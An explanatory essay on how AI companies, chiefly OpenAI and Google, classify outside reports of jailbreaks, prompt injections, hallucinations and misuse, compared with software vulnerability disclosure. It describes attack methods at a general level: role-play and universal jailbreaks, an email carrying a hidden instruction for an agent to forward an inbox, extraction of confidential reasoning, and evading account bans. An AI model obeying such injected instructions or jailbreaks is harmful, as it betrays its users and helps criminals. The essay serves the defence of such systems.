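# Reporting dangerous capabilities to AI developers: which findings count as vulnerabilities and which as limitations of the model

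## Vulnerabilities, limitations and misuse: the background

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, regularly hear from outsiders who have got a model to do something harmful. The company must then classify each finding. Some are vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone break a system's security or safety rules and that the system's owner is responsible for fixing. Others are inherent limitations, which are failures, such as stating falsehoods, that result from how current models work and have no single fix. Many reports don't fit clearly into either category because they concern misuse-enabling behaviour, meaning model behaviour that helps a person do harm on purpose.

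A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents may get back a court case that never took place. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about such inventions. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026). Part of that rise may come from judges checking more carefully. A developer can reduce the rate of invention with better training and can warn users, but it cannot fix the problem by correcting one invented case, because no particular line of code produced it.

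A chatbot might explain how to open a cheap padlock with a strip cut from a drinks can. The answer would help a thief, but it would also help someone who has lost a key, and anyone can find it with a search engine in a few seconds. Information like this is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A developer may well decide to allow the answer, because a refusal would annoy people who have lost their keys and stop very few thieves.

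It is more serious when a gang gets help it could not have found elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members to get round chatbots' safeguards to troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. They do not say how much of this the group could have done with a search engine and a few manuals, which is what a developer would most need to know. If it could have done very little, the company has an urgent problem. The difficult reports fall between the padlock case and this one.

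### How a software bug gets reported

AI companies borrowed their procedure for handling these reports from software security. For example, a researcher might notice that an online shop displays each invoice at a web address ending in a number, and that changing the number brings up somebody else's invoice.

A company should have a vulnerability disclosure policy, which is a public statement of what outsiders may report, how to report it, and what protection they get. A researcher checks the policy's scope before reporting anything. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, gives advice on writing such a policy. It recommends making the scope as wide as possible because arbitrary limits do not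 hold back attackers. It also recommends a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers or penalise their accounts. Some companies also run a bug bounty, which pays for reports within a stated scope.

She then sends a report with a summary and a proof of concept. Testers should exploit a weakness only as far as needed to confirm it, so she opens only one stranger's invoice. The shop acknowledges the report, ideally within two or three business days, and tries to reproduce the problem. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken vulnerability reports since 1988, notes in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* that some reporters describe a problem too loosely for anyone to reproduce it. The invoice bug is easy to reproduce, because anyone who changes the number gets the wrong invoice every time.

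The flaw then gets a severity grade, often a number from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which estimates the technical impact and the likelihood of exploitation. The engineers use the grade to decide how soon to work on the flaw. They add a check that the customer owns the invoice, the researcher confirms that it works, and the team looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the shop. Finally, the shop publishes an advisory, usually with an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue so that everybody can refer to the flaw by the same name. This process is called coordinated disclosure because the flaw is first reported privately and then published after a fix or an agreed delay. OpenAI asks for the same order in its policy on security reports, with secrecy while it works on a fix and then a timeline that it agrees with the reporter.

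This works because the invoice bug is one discrete fault in code that the shop owns and can change, and because the people harmed are the shop's other customers. An older CVE definition, which the US standards agency NIST reproduces in *Vulnerabilities*, describes a weakness in "computational logic" and adds that mitigation "typically involves coding changes". The formal definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) depends on the kind of harm those customers suffer, a negative impact on "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Roughly, this means that somebody reads data they should not see, alters it, or takes the system down.

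Language models fit poorly into the usual practice of reporting software vulnerabilities. When a model invents a court case, there is no faulty line of code behind it, and the person harmed is often the user who would report it. When a chatbot helps a gang, the gang member is a customer using his own account and has not broken into anything. No data leaks, the service stays up, and the victim is a stranger who may never have heard of the company. Problems are also harder to reproduce, because chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance and can refuse a dangerous request one day but fulfil it the next. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adds that users of a hosted model cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the old problem once the company has changed the model.

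Some people in the industry think that models mostly do not belong in the CVE system for tracking vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE entries track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", whereas most attacks on models, including jailbreaks, exploit properties that all machine learning systems share. An entry for one model would therefore only repeat that models are open to known kinds of attack. NVIDIA makes one exception, for models whose training data somebody has deliberately poisoned, because the poisoned file is a specific object that people can track.

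This is a good argument about model files, but it applies less widely than it first appears to. Under the CVE Program's rules, those who assign identifiers should do so whether or not a fix is available, and they may not base the decision on the type of technology alone (the rules list artificial intelligence among the examples). NVIDIA also accepts that the fault can lie in the application around the model. It compares the model to a database that answers every query it receives. When an attacker submits a malicious query through a web form, the fault lies in the application that failed to screen it. A company that sells a chatbot runs the application as well as the model, so by NVIDIA's reasoning it can still put a fix in the application.

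### What the model can do, and what the safeguards let through

Where that fix would go depends on how a chatbot learns to refuse requests. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The model absorbs, in some form, much of what people have written about chemistry, locks and computer networks, including the harmful parts. The developer then trains the model further on examples of better and worse answers. For a dangerous request, the better answer is a refusal, so this training makes the model more likely to refuse similar requests.

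This refusal training changes what the model tends to produce but leaves most of its underlying knowledge intact. An oddly phrased request, or a story in which a character needs the recipe, can fall outside the situations that the training covered, and the model then uses that knowledge in its answer.

So developers add more safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as quoted by the security company Intigriti, lists refusal training, "unlearning" (training meant to remove particular knowledge) and auxiliary classifiers. A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Developers may also monitor for suspicious patterns across many conversations and ban accounts. Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent might have to get past a classifier on the question, the model's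 own training, a classifier on the answer, and then a reviewer who reads the logs the next day.

With these layers in place, finding that the model can do something is different from finding that a safeguard failed to stop it. If a tester inside the company switches the safeguards off and finds that the model can write working malicious software, that is a finding about its capability, and the company may respond by building more protection before release. If an outsider then gets the same software out of the public product, the model is no more capable than before, but a particular safeguard has failed, and the company can find out which one.

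Cattell and colleagues use documentation to make the same distinction. A model card describes a single model, and a system card describes the whole product around it. A developer may warn in the model card that the model can generate hate speech, but state in the system card that a separate detector blocks it. If the finished product then produces hate speech, that contradicts the developer's claim. Under a narrow version of this idea in the CVE rules, evading a detector should not normally count as a vulnerability unless, for instance, the product is explicitly claimed to detect that specific pattern.

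Failed safeguards can also be fixed, at least one at a time. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises two sets of government tests on OpenAI's products. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, that could let an attacker take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. These were close to ordinary software bugs, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and found more than a dozen weaknesses. The repairs included retraining classifiers and changing how OpenAI enforced its policies. Such repairs are more complicated than a patch, but a company can still make them in response to a report.

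*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, describes a competition in which people attacked many different models. The more capable models resisted only slightly better. The speaker credits the large gains in resistance to companies that deliberately invested in the problem, for example by adding separate classifiers. If resistance to misuse depends that heavily on effort, it is hard to attribute every failure to the limits of the technology.

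Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks recur in these reports. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers. The difference matters to whoever has to respond, because one bad answer may be a fluke, while a universal jailbreak can be reused across the whole class. Universal jailbreaks are not rare. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research that used combinations of simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of them in two out of four leading models.

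In a prompt injection, a third party plants text that a model reads and obeys against its user's interest. An email might contain a hidden instruction for an AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The user is the victim, as the shop's customers were, but there may still be no single faulty line of code to correct.

Official bodies have begun to treat failed safeguards somewhat like security flaws in software. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published a post on how far the comparison holds, which AISI lists as *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies thought bug bounties for safeguards could be useful in the way that disclosure has been for ordinary software.

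### Uplift and baseline

To judge how much a safeguard failure matters, a developer also needs to know the uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with existing tools and models. These existing tools and models are called the baseline.

Suppose 100 beginners attempt a type of online fraud using search engines and publicly available software, and 20 succeed. Another 100 similar beginners try with a new chatbot, and 23 succeed. The uplift is 3 percentage points. For a harder crime, the figures might be 2 without the chatbot and 30 with it, an uplift of 28 points. A screenshot of the chatbot's answer would not reveal this difference and could look equally alarming in both cases.

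The result depends heavily on the baseline. If a rival company's model, free to download, already gets 27 out of 100 beginners through the harder crime, the new chatbot adds only 3 points to that. Its developer could fairly argue that blocking it would achieve little. But if every developer uses the others' models as the baseline, each can report a small uplift even though together they have raised the success rate from 2 in 100 to 30.

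Software security has always involved a comparison of this kind. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines the term in plain language as a feature that lets an attacker perform actions that "wouldn't otherwise be available to them". For the invoice bug, "otherwise" means with an ordinary customer's access, which the shop can check in its own permissions. For a chatbot, it means with access to libraries, search engines, knowledgeable friends and every competing model. No company can look that up in its own records, so somebody has to run an experiment or make a judgement.

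### The wider notion of a flaw

Cattell and colleagues propose "flaw" as a broader term than "vulnerability" for problems with AI. They define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The intent is what the developer built the model for. The scope covers the model's limits, including known problems that the developer has no plan or ability to solve in the coming year. A supposedly unbiased model that turns out to be biased against some group has a flaw in this sense, even though no attacker is involved.

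They do not count every mistake as a flaw. Their example is a spam filter, which everybody expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed email provides perhaps one more training example, and even thousands of misses may change very little. A report of an easy, repeatable method for getting past the filter is much more useful, because it may force the company to change how the filter works. By this reasoning, a single court case invented by a chatbot is an expected error, which they call an "inherent limitation" of machine learning, while a reliable way to get around the chatbot's refusals is a flaw. They also accept that some outputs are so bad that a single instance counts as a flaw.

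The weakness is that the developer writes the statement of intent and scope, so a developer who promises little will have few reportable flaws. Cattell and colleagues observe that many possible reports would not count against a base model released for others to build on, as the French company Mistral's was, simply because of its stated purpose. They recognize this risk and would not let the company alone decide whether a report is valid.

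Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, instead define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. They credit the definition in part to an earlier paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). It is very nearly the second half of the CVE definition, which refers to "an explicit or implicit security policy", but it covers other concerns besides security. Because the policy can be implicit, a flaw can be reported even if the company has no written rule against it. Invented court cases can therefore count, since hardly anyone would say that a chatbot's makers are content for it to fabricate evidence. The padlock answer probably doesn't count, unless the company has a rule against it.

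The broader word, "flaw", is useful for receiving reports. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that people often struggled to tell which kinds of report each one accepted. The security forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for instance, accepted only vulnerabilities. But as Longpre and colleagues define the word, something can be a flaw even if there is no attacker and no available fix. A company that fully adopted the definition would therefore have a long list of flaws and no way to tell which ones it had a duty to repair.

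## OpenAI: from refusing all model issues to a bounty for abuse

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023, offering $200 for minor findings and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023). The platform Bugcrowd handled submissions and payments. The bounty was for ordinary security flaws, such as a way to expose API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use the model. OpenAI did not want screenshots of ChatGPT explaining how to commit crimes, and above that part of the rules it put a warning in capitals telling readers to stop and not to skim.

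### The 2023 rules

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty, it excluded anything about the content of prompts and responses. Its examples were jailbreaks and getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things, or write malicious code. OpenAI explained that model safety issues fit badly in a bug bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and dealing with them often takes substantial research.

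OpenAI listed hallucinations separately. The word usually refers to invented facts, such as fake court cases, but OpenAI's examples were of a model pretending to do something bad, to reveal secrets, or to be a computer running code. A tester can easily mistake this for a real break-in. ChatGPT can also run real code inside a sandbox, an area sealed off from the rest of OpenAI's systems, and testers sometimes wrongly thought they had escaped from it. OpenAI asked anyone who believed they had escaped to include the output of a command that identifies the machine's operating system. OpenAI probably meant the hallucination rule more to reduce false alarms than to settle whether falsehoods do harm.

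OpenAI would pay for a model issue only if it also had a directly verifiable security impact on a service covered by the programme. For example, if a prompt made ChatGPT print another customer's billing address, the finding should qualify, but only because it exposed the address.

Everything else went to a separate feedback form on model behaviour. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to people who researched model issues within the rules, and said it might reward academic work on model safety in very limited cases. But people who used the form did not get most of what the bounty offered. Bounty reporters could expect a prompt first response, help validating the problem, a timely repair, and credit if they were first to report something that led to a change in code or configuration.

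In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, one user complains that even a comprehensive report will probably get no answer, and suggests that reviewers could at least mark each report as a duplicate, inaccurate or already resolved. Another replies that many problems have no "drop-in fix", and that training a model to refuse every jailbreak built on role play would produce a model that will not play role-playing games.

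Both users have a point, because the complaint is about how OpenAI handles a report and the reply is about whether it can fix the problem. A company can acknowledge a report, reproduce the problem and grade it without knowing how to fix it. OpenAI said it excluded model issues from the bounty because they were hard to fix, but the exclusion also kept them out of the process that guaranteed an answer.

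In its November 2025 policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI used the word "vulnerabilities" slightly more broadly than before, referring to jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses as "AI model safety vulnerabilities". It still declined to give them CVE numbers and asked people to report them through "dedicated channels".

### The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The teams for both bounties sort the submissions and can move them between the programmes.

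Most of the new scope concerns agents, versions of the model that act on a user's behalf. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser, the coding tool Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services. OpenAI will pay for a prompt injection that makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak their sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time.

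That threshold is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a hidden instruction on a popular web page succeeds one time in ten. If 10,000 agents visit the page, about 1,000 will obey it, yet the attack falls far short of the threshold. The rule makes more sense as a way to save staff time. A reviewer who tries a 50% attack five times will see it work at least once in about 97% of cases, compared with about 41% for a one-in-ten attack. OpenAI has good reason to want reports that its staff can confirm quickly, but an attack that rarely succeeds can still do a lot of damage when the attacker can easily repeat it.

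OpenAI also accepts reports of an agent carrying out a disallowed action at scale on OpenAI's own website, and of an agent taking some other potentially harmful action. Reports of the second kind must indicate "plausible and material harm", which OpenAI's announcement does not define. Tricking an agent into ordering the wrong pizza would presumably not count as material harm. If an agent sent a customer's savings to a stranger, the harm would clearly be material, but the reporter would still have to show that this could plausibly happen to a real customer.

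The second category, proprietary information, includes cases where a model's answer reveals confidential information about its reasoning, the working it generates before it answers. This is a departure from 2023 because the whole problem can lie in the text of a response. Like a jailbreaker, the person who finds it may have written a prompt that gets the model to produce text OpenAI trained it to withhold.

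The third category is account and platform integrity. It covers ways to bypass OpenAI's controls on automated use, manipulate the signals it uses to decide which accounts to trust, or evade a suspension or ban. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, also includes bugs that let someone create accounts in bulk. Flaws that give users access to features or data beyond their permissions belong in OpenAI's security programme instead.

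According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*, every submission must concern a design or implementation issue that an attacker can abuse to cause material harm, and there must be clear steps to address it. OpenAI told researchers that it pays for "bug fixes" and cannot reward "general product improvements". SecurityWeek reports that the highest reward, $7,500, is for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues submitted with recommended mitigations. OpenAI keeps discretion over the amounts.

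Under an added clause, OpenAI may also pay, case by case, for a flaw outside the three categories if it opens a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In 2023 OpenAI turned away all model safety issues on the grounds that they lacked a discrete fix. A reporter can now at least argue that a particular issue has one.

This leaves much of the work to the reporter. Someone outside the company can show that a prompt works, but usually cannot tell whether the cause is the model's training, a classifier that missed the request, or a setting that let the request bypass the classifier. Each cause has a different remedy, so a reporter could find a serious, fixable flaw without being able to say how to fix it.

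General jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that yield rude language or information "easily findable via search engines". The wording leaves some doubt about worse cases. OpenAI says flatly that jailbreaks are out of scope for the programme, but a few lines later it excludes general content-policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact". A jailbreak that demonstrably helps people commit a serious crime falls under the flat exclusion but might be accepted under the case-by-case clause, and a researcher cannot know which applies before submitting it.

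The announcement does not mention hallucinations. A court case invented by a model would probably not meet the general conditions anyway, because there is no attacker and no clear remedy.

OpenAI appears not to have changed this scope since March. In November 2026 it raised rewards in its security programme. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes higher payments for software vulnerabilities and a multiplier for high-quality reports. OpenAI justifies the multiplier by saying that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers develop a fix, because it isolates the bug and shows when someone can exploit it. The top security reward had already risen from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

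The gap between $7,500 and $172,000 probably exaggerates the difference in what a typical researcher earns. Quinn found that the safety programme had paid two rewards in its first few days, averaging $500, while the security programme's average over the previous three months was $590.95. Two payments are too few for a reliable comparison, but most security reporters were clearly earning far less than the maximum.

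### Does a jailbreak have a discrete fix?

Jailbreaks are harder to fix than the online shop's invoice bug. A tester might get ChatGPT to write a phone scam script by asking for a scene in a play. OpenAI can train the model to refuse that prompt and many variations on it, but another tester may get the same script by asking for a radio drama. OpenAI's 2023 reason fairly describes jailbreaks in general, since no company has found a change that ends them.

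But a bounty pays for individual findings. Software companies have spent decades fixing web forms that pass malicious queries to a database, and they pay for each new one without expecting it to be the last. A jailbreak is suitable for a bounty if the company can take a specific step against it and check that the step worked.

OpenAI's own experience suggests that a developer can often act on reports of weaknesses in its safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the weaknesses that UK AISI found in OpenAI's biological safeguards. AISI searched for universal jailbreaks and found some that worked against OpenAI's monitoring systems. OpenAI used them as a test set to measure and improve the monitoring. AISI also found errors in how OpenAI had configured its products, which let malicious content get in or out without triggering moderation. These errors were discrete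 faults, and OpenAI changed the configuration.

Under the 2023 rules, an outsider who found the same things would probably have had to submit them through the feedback form as safety bypasses. AISI, by contrast, had roughly weekly meetings with OpenAI's staff, prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of the internal models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off account bans for the testers. When AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and AISI tried again.

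Whether a jailbreak has a discrete fix depends partly on the company. A company can treat a jailbreak as a specific job if it has people who can retrain a classifier, a set of known attacks to test against, and a way to get findings to those people. The same jailbreak will look like a general limitation to a company that has only a feedback form and a research team that reviews the results when it next trains a model. OpenAI has since built more of this capacity to handle jailbreaks individually. In the system card for GPT-5.6, a model it released in 2026, OpenAI writes: "As jailbreaks are reported, we reproduce, mitigate and retest". It also used over 700,000 hours of computing, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

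The original reason still has some merit. The work with AISI took months, and when OpenAI wrote about it, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger but did not consider universal attacks impossible. By the end, finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned. The problem came back in a different field with a later model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but AISI could not verify how well the final version held up.

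This makes fixing a jailbreak less certain and more expensive than fixing an invoice page. It might also justify limits on a public programme, because a company that paid for every jailbreak could receive far more reports than its staff could handle. But it could instead pay only for serious, reusable jailbreaks, as OpenAI does in a private programme for biology. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that a universal jailbreak in that programme can earn $50,000.

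The public programme's categories also suggest that OpenAI does not decide by whether a flaw can be fixed. It accepts reports of prompt injection, which has no complete fix either, and of prompts that extract a model's confidential reasoning, which probably have none. Who the flaw harms seems to predict OpenAI's decisions better. A hijacked agent harms a customer, while leaked reasoning and evaded bans harm OpenAI itself. Most of the jailbreaks that OpenAI rejects endanger third parties.

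A more charitable explanation is that harm to customers and to OpenAI is easier to confirm. A reviewer can see that an agent forwarded an inbox or that a banned user regained access. To judge a scam script, the reviewer needs to know how much more it helps a scammer than what is already available, and a demonstration of the jailbreak does not show that. Both explanations may be partly right.

### Where a report about a fraud ring would go

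Suppose a researcher gets into a private chat group where a gang discusses rental fraud. The members use ChatGPT to write advertisements for flats that do not exist and to answer victims in several languages. They also share a role-play prompt that stops the model from refusing when the fraud becomes obvious. The researcher has the prompt, copies of the messages, and evidence that people have lost deposits.

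The security bounty would not accept this submission, because nobody has broken into anything. The Safety Bug Bounty excludes it by default, because the prompt is a jailbreak. The researcher could try the case-by-case clause, since the abuse is real and documented, but that clause refers to a direct path to "user harm". The people who lost their deposits may never have used ChatGPT, and if OpenAI reads "user" literally, the submission fails.

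It might also fail on the remedy. A recommendation that ChatGPT should improve at spotting fraud sounds like a general product improvement. OpenAI could block the exact prompt, but the gang would reword it. A rule against writing advertisements for flats would be specific and easy to check, but it would mostly inconvenience honest landlords. The best remedy is probably to train a classifier on this prompt and others like it, as OpenAI did with AISI's findings. It is hard to guess whether a bounty reviewer would call that "discrete".

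The researcher would have a better chance if the gang had an agent post the advertisements and message the victims, because the case could then count as a harmful action by an agentic product, with plausible and material harm. If OpenAI bans the gang and the members get back in by defeating its checks on new accounts, that method clearly falls under account and platform integrity. OpenAI could then pay the researcher for reporting the method, though not for reporting what the gang did with ChatGPT.

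Otherwise, the natural place to report is OpenAI's *Report Content* form, which covers policy violations and illegal content. The form asks for web addresses where available and, if the reporter thinks the content is illegal, the specific law it breaks. It doesn't mention a reward. The reporter should get an acknowledgement, and if OpenAI acts on a violation, it will notify the content's owner, in this case the fraudster. OpenAI does not promise to tell the reporter the outcome.

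This route works best for content the reporter can open. OpenAI also lets people flag a message in ChatGPT as a "Safety or Legal concern", or report a shared link or a customised version of the chatbot. The gang's conversations are private, so the researcher has no link to give. The researcher could run the prompt and flag the answer, but OpenAI would learn little about the gang from a test conversation.

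OpenAI does look for such groups itself. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* describes an organised crime network, apparently based in Cambodia, that tried to use ChatGPT to streamline its operations. According to a statement quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI concentrates on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". This approach suits fraud because a request to translate a message or build a website looks innocent until someone sees the other requests from the same account.

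When OpenAI finds a gang this way, it can quickly ban the accounts without changing the model. But other gangs may have the same prompt, and the ban doesn't stop them from using it. OpenAI could deal with both problems only if the researcher's evidence reached both the staff who ban accounts and those who train the classifiers. It may well pass such evidence between the two groups, but neither the content form nor the Safety Bug Bounty's published terms commit it to doing so.

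## Google: harm already possible by other means does not count

OpenAI rejected jailbreak reports in 2023, saying that jailbreaks had no discrete fix. Google could not easily have given the same reason, because it had been paying outsiders since 2018 to report problems it did not expect to remove.

### Features that people can abuse

Google calls these problems abuse risks, meaning product features that can cause unexpected damage to a user or platform when used in unexpected ways. Google's example, in *What is an abuse risk?*, is an app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends already use it. If the app doesn't limit lookups, a spammer can enter millions of phone numbers and keep the ones that belong to real users. The feature is working as designed, and removing it would hurt legitimate users. Capping lookups keeps the feature but makes the abuse too slow to be worthwhile.

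Google pays for reports of abuse methods that work at scale, not for reports that someone is abusing a feature. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a way to shift a business's rating on Google Maps with a mass of fake reviews that Google's systems miss would qualify, but a tip that one restaurant's reviews look fake would not. According to *Announcing new reward amounts for abuse risk researchers* (Henson and Hupa, 2020), a report earns a reward if it leads to a change in the product's code, but not if it leads only to the removal of abusive content. By then the programme had found more than 750 abuse risks previously unknown to Google, and Google was raising the top reward from $5,000 to $13,337.

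The size of a reward depends on how likely the attack is and how much damage it would do. Google judges the damage mainly by the number of users at risk and the sensitivity of their data. It rejects reports of one-off abuse, and usually rejects reports with no clear victim or of attacks that affect only the attacker's own use of the product.

Jailbreaks fit this scheme only partly. A universal jailbreak is like the fake-review technique because both are reusable ways to get past a protection, and a single bad answer is like a single fake review. But the immediate result of a jailbreak is shown only to the person who typed it, and anyone the answer later helps to harm may be neither a Google user nor part of a Google platform.

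### The 2023 criteria

In October 2023 Google extended its bounty to generative AI. Google (2023) set out the scope as a table of attack scenarios, which in shortened form looks like this:

| Kind of attack | Google accepts | Google turns away |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative prompts | Injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets; injections into tools whose answers decide something about users; extraction of the model's opening instructions, if they contain sensitive information | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other bad content in the reporter's own session |
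| Extraction of training data | Sensitive, non-public data | Public or harmless data |
| Tampering with a model or its training data | Cases where the model's output changes a victim's account or data | – |
| Inputs that make a model misjudge what it sees | A reliable way to fool a security control for malicious ends | Errors with no feasible path to harm for Google or its users |
| Theft of a model | The exact design or weights of a confidential model | Inexact copies, or models that are not confidential |

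Nearly everything in the middle column harms another user or exposes one of Google's secrets, except in the fourth row, where the victim could be anybody. A small change to a file that reliably fools a malware scanner would presumably qualify for that row. A universal jailbreak can similarly fool the classifier that screens a chatbot's requests, so without the explicit exclusion in the first row, a reporter could reasonably have argued that it belonged in the fourth.

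### Already possible with other tools

For flaws outside these categories, Google rejects reports of a harmful use of its AI if the same thing is "already possible with other tools". Its two examples are finding a vulnerability in open source software, which people could already do with public static analysis tools (programs that scan source code for known kinds of mistake), and getting the answer to a harmful question when that answer is already online.

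This rule tests for uplift, meaning whether the model makes more harm possible than public tools and the web already do. It rightly excludes the padlock answer from the first section, and it leaves Google's staff with fewer such reports to review.

Whether a harm was already possible is a yes-or-no question, but most help is a matter of degree. The steps of a dangerous procedure might be scattered across forty papers, some of them wrong. A specialist with a free month could assemble them, so in one sense the answer is already online, but a chatbot that assembles them in a minute gives a beginner something new. Google's wording does not make clear whether information that is this hard to assemble counts as "available".

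The rental fraud gang raises a similar problem. Its members could always have written false advertisements with a word processor and a dictionary, but with a chatbot three of them might answer several hundred victims a day in languages they do not speak. Google's abuse programme focuses on that kind of change in volume. Anyone can look up one phone number, and the lookup becomes an abuse risk only when someone can do it a million times. By the same reasoning, a model that lets people commit an old harm on a much larger scale ought to count, even though the harm was possible before.

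The baseline also goes out of date. Comparing a chatbot with a code scanner was reasonable in 2023. Two years later, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) reported that Google's own AI-based tools had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested, widely used software. People had presumably already run ordinary scanners over much of that code, so an attacker who got a chatbot to do the same work would gain more than a scanner offers. The 2026 Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has an axis for capability gain, also based on comparison with existing tools.

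Google excludes reports that show no uplift, but this test decides less than it seems to, because the criteria separately exclude jailbreaks, whatever the answer contains. If somebody jailbroke Gemini to produce a weapon recipe that existed nowhere else, the finding would pass the test and still be out of scope.

### Three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reviews the first year of Google's AI bug bounties. Google had received over 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, about the same rate as in Google's other bounties. Researchers kept asking for jailbreaks to be in scope, and Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for excluding them.

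Their first reason is that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. This is true, but the spammer with the contact list also works from his own account, and the harm reaches other people later. Google's abuse reviewers already assess that kind of delayed harm. Under the abuse rules, reports may take longer than a week because staff have to study the motives and incentives of real abusers. Judging who would use a jailbreak, and for what, is the same sort of work, though it is harder than judging a spam technique, especially if it requires a chemist.

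The second reason is that Google pays whoever reports a bug first, so it has to know whether two reports describe the same bug. If one tester gets a scam script by asking for a stage play and another by asking for a radio drama, it is not obvious whether Google owes one reward or two. The abuse rules already offer a rough answer, since they let the reward panel make a single payment for several closely related reports. Some reporters would feel cheated, but that seems a weak reason to reject all such reports.

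Brown and Jaycox suggest that any particular model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and that "fully mitigating them may be completely infeasible". They still write that jailbreaks have real negative effects and that Google constantly works on better mitigations. They also planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to find objective ways of grading them and spotting duplicates.

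Because chatbots' answers vary, Google also has trouble with the reports it does accept. Its staff may be unable to reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. They cannot tell whether they are making a mistake, the reporter made one, or the behaviour appears about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, a reviewer who tries the prompt 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it work.

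### The AI Vulnerability Reward Program of 2025

On 6 October 2025 Google moved AI reports from its abuse programme to a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. By then it had paid over $430,000 for AI-related findings. Most of that probably came from one invitation-only event in Tokyo that April, where participants submitted more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

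The main change was to put abuse and security issues under one set of rules. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google's engineering managers admitted that the scope "wasn't always clear" and that the company's handling of AI-related abuse had caused confusion. A single panel now reviews every report and pays the highest amount the report qualifies for as either an abuse or a security issue, so researchers no longer lose money by choosing the wrong label. The programme covers issues in which interaction with a language model or other generative AI system is integral.

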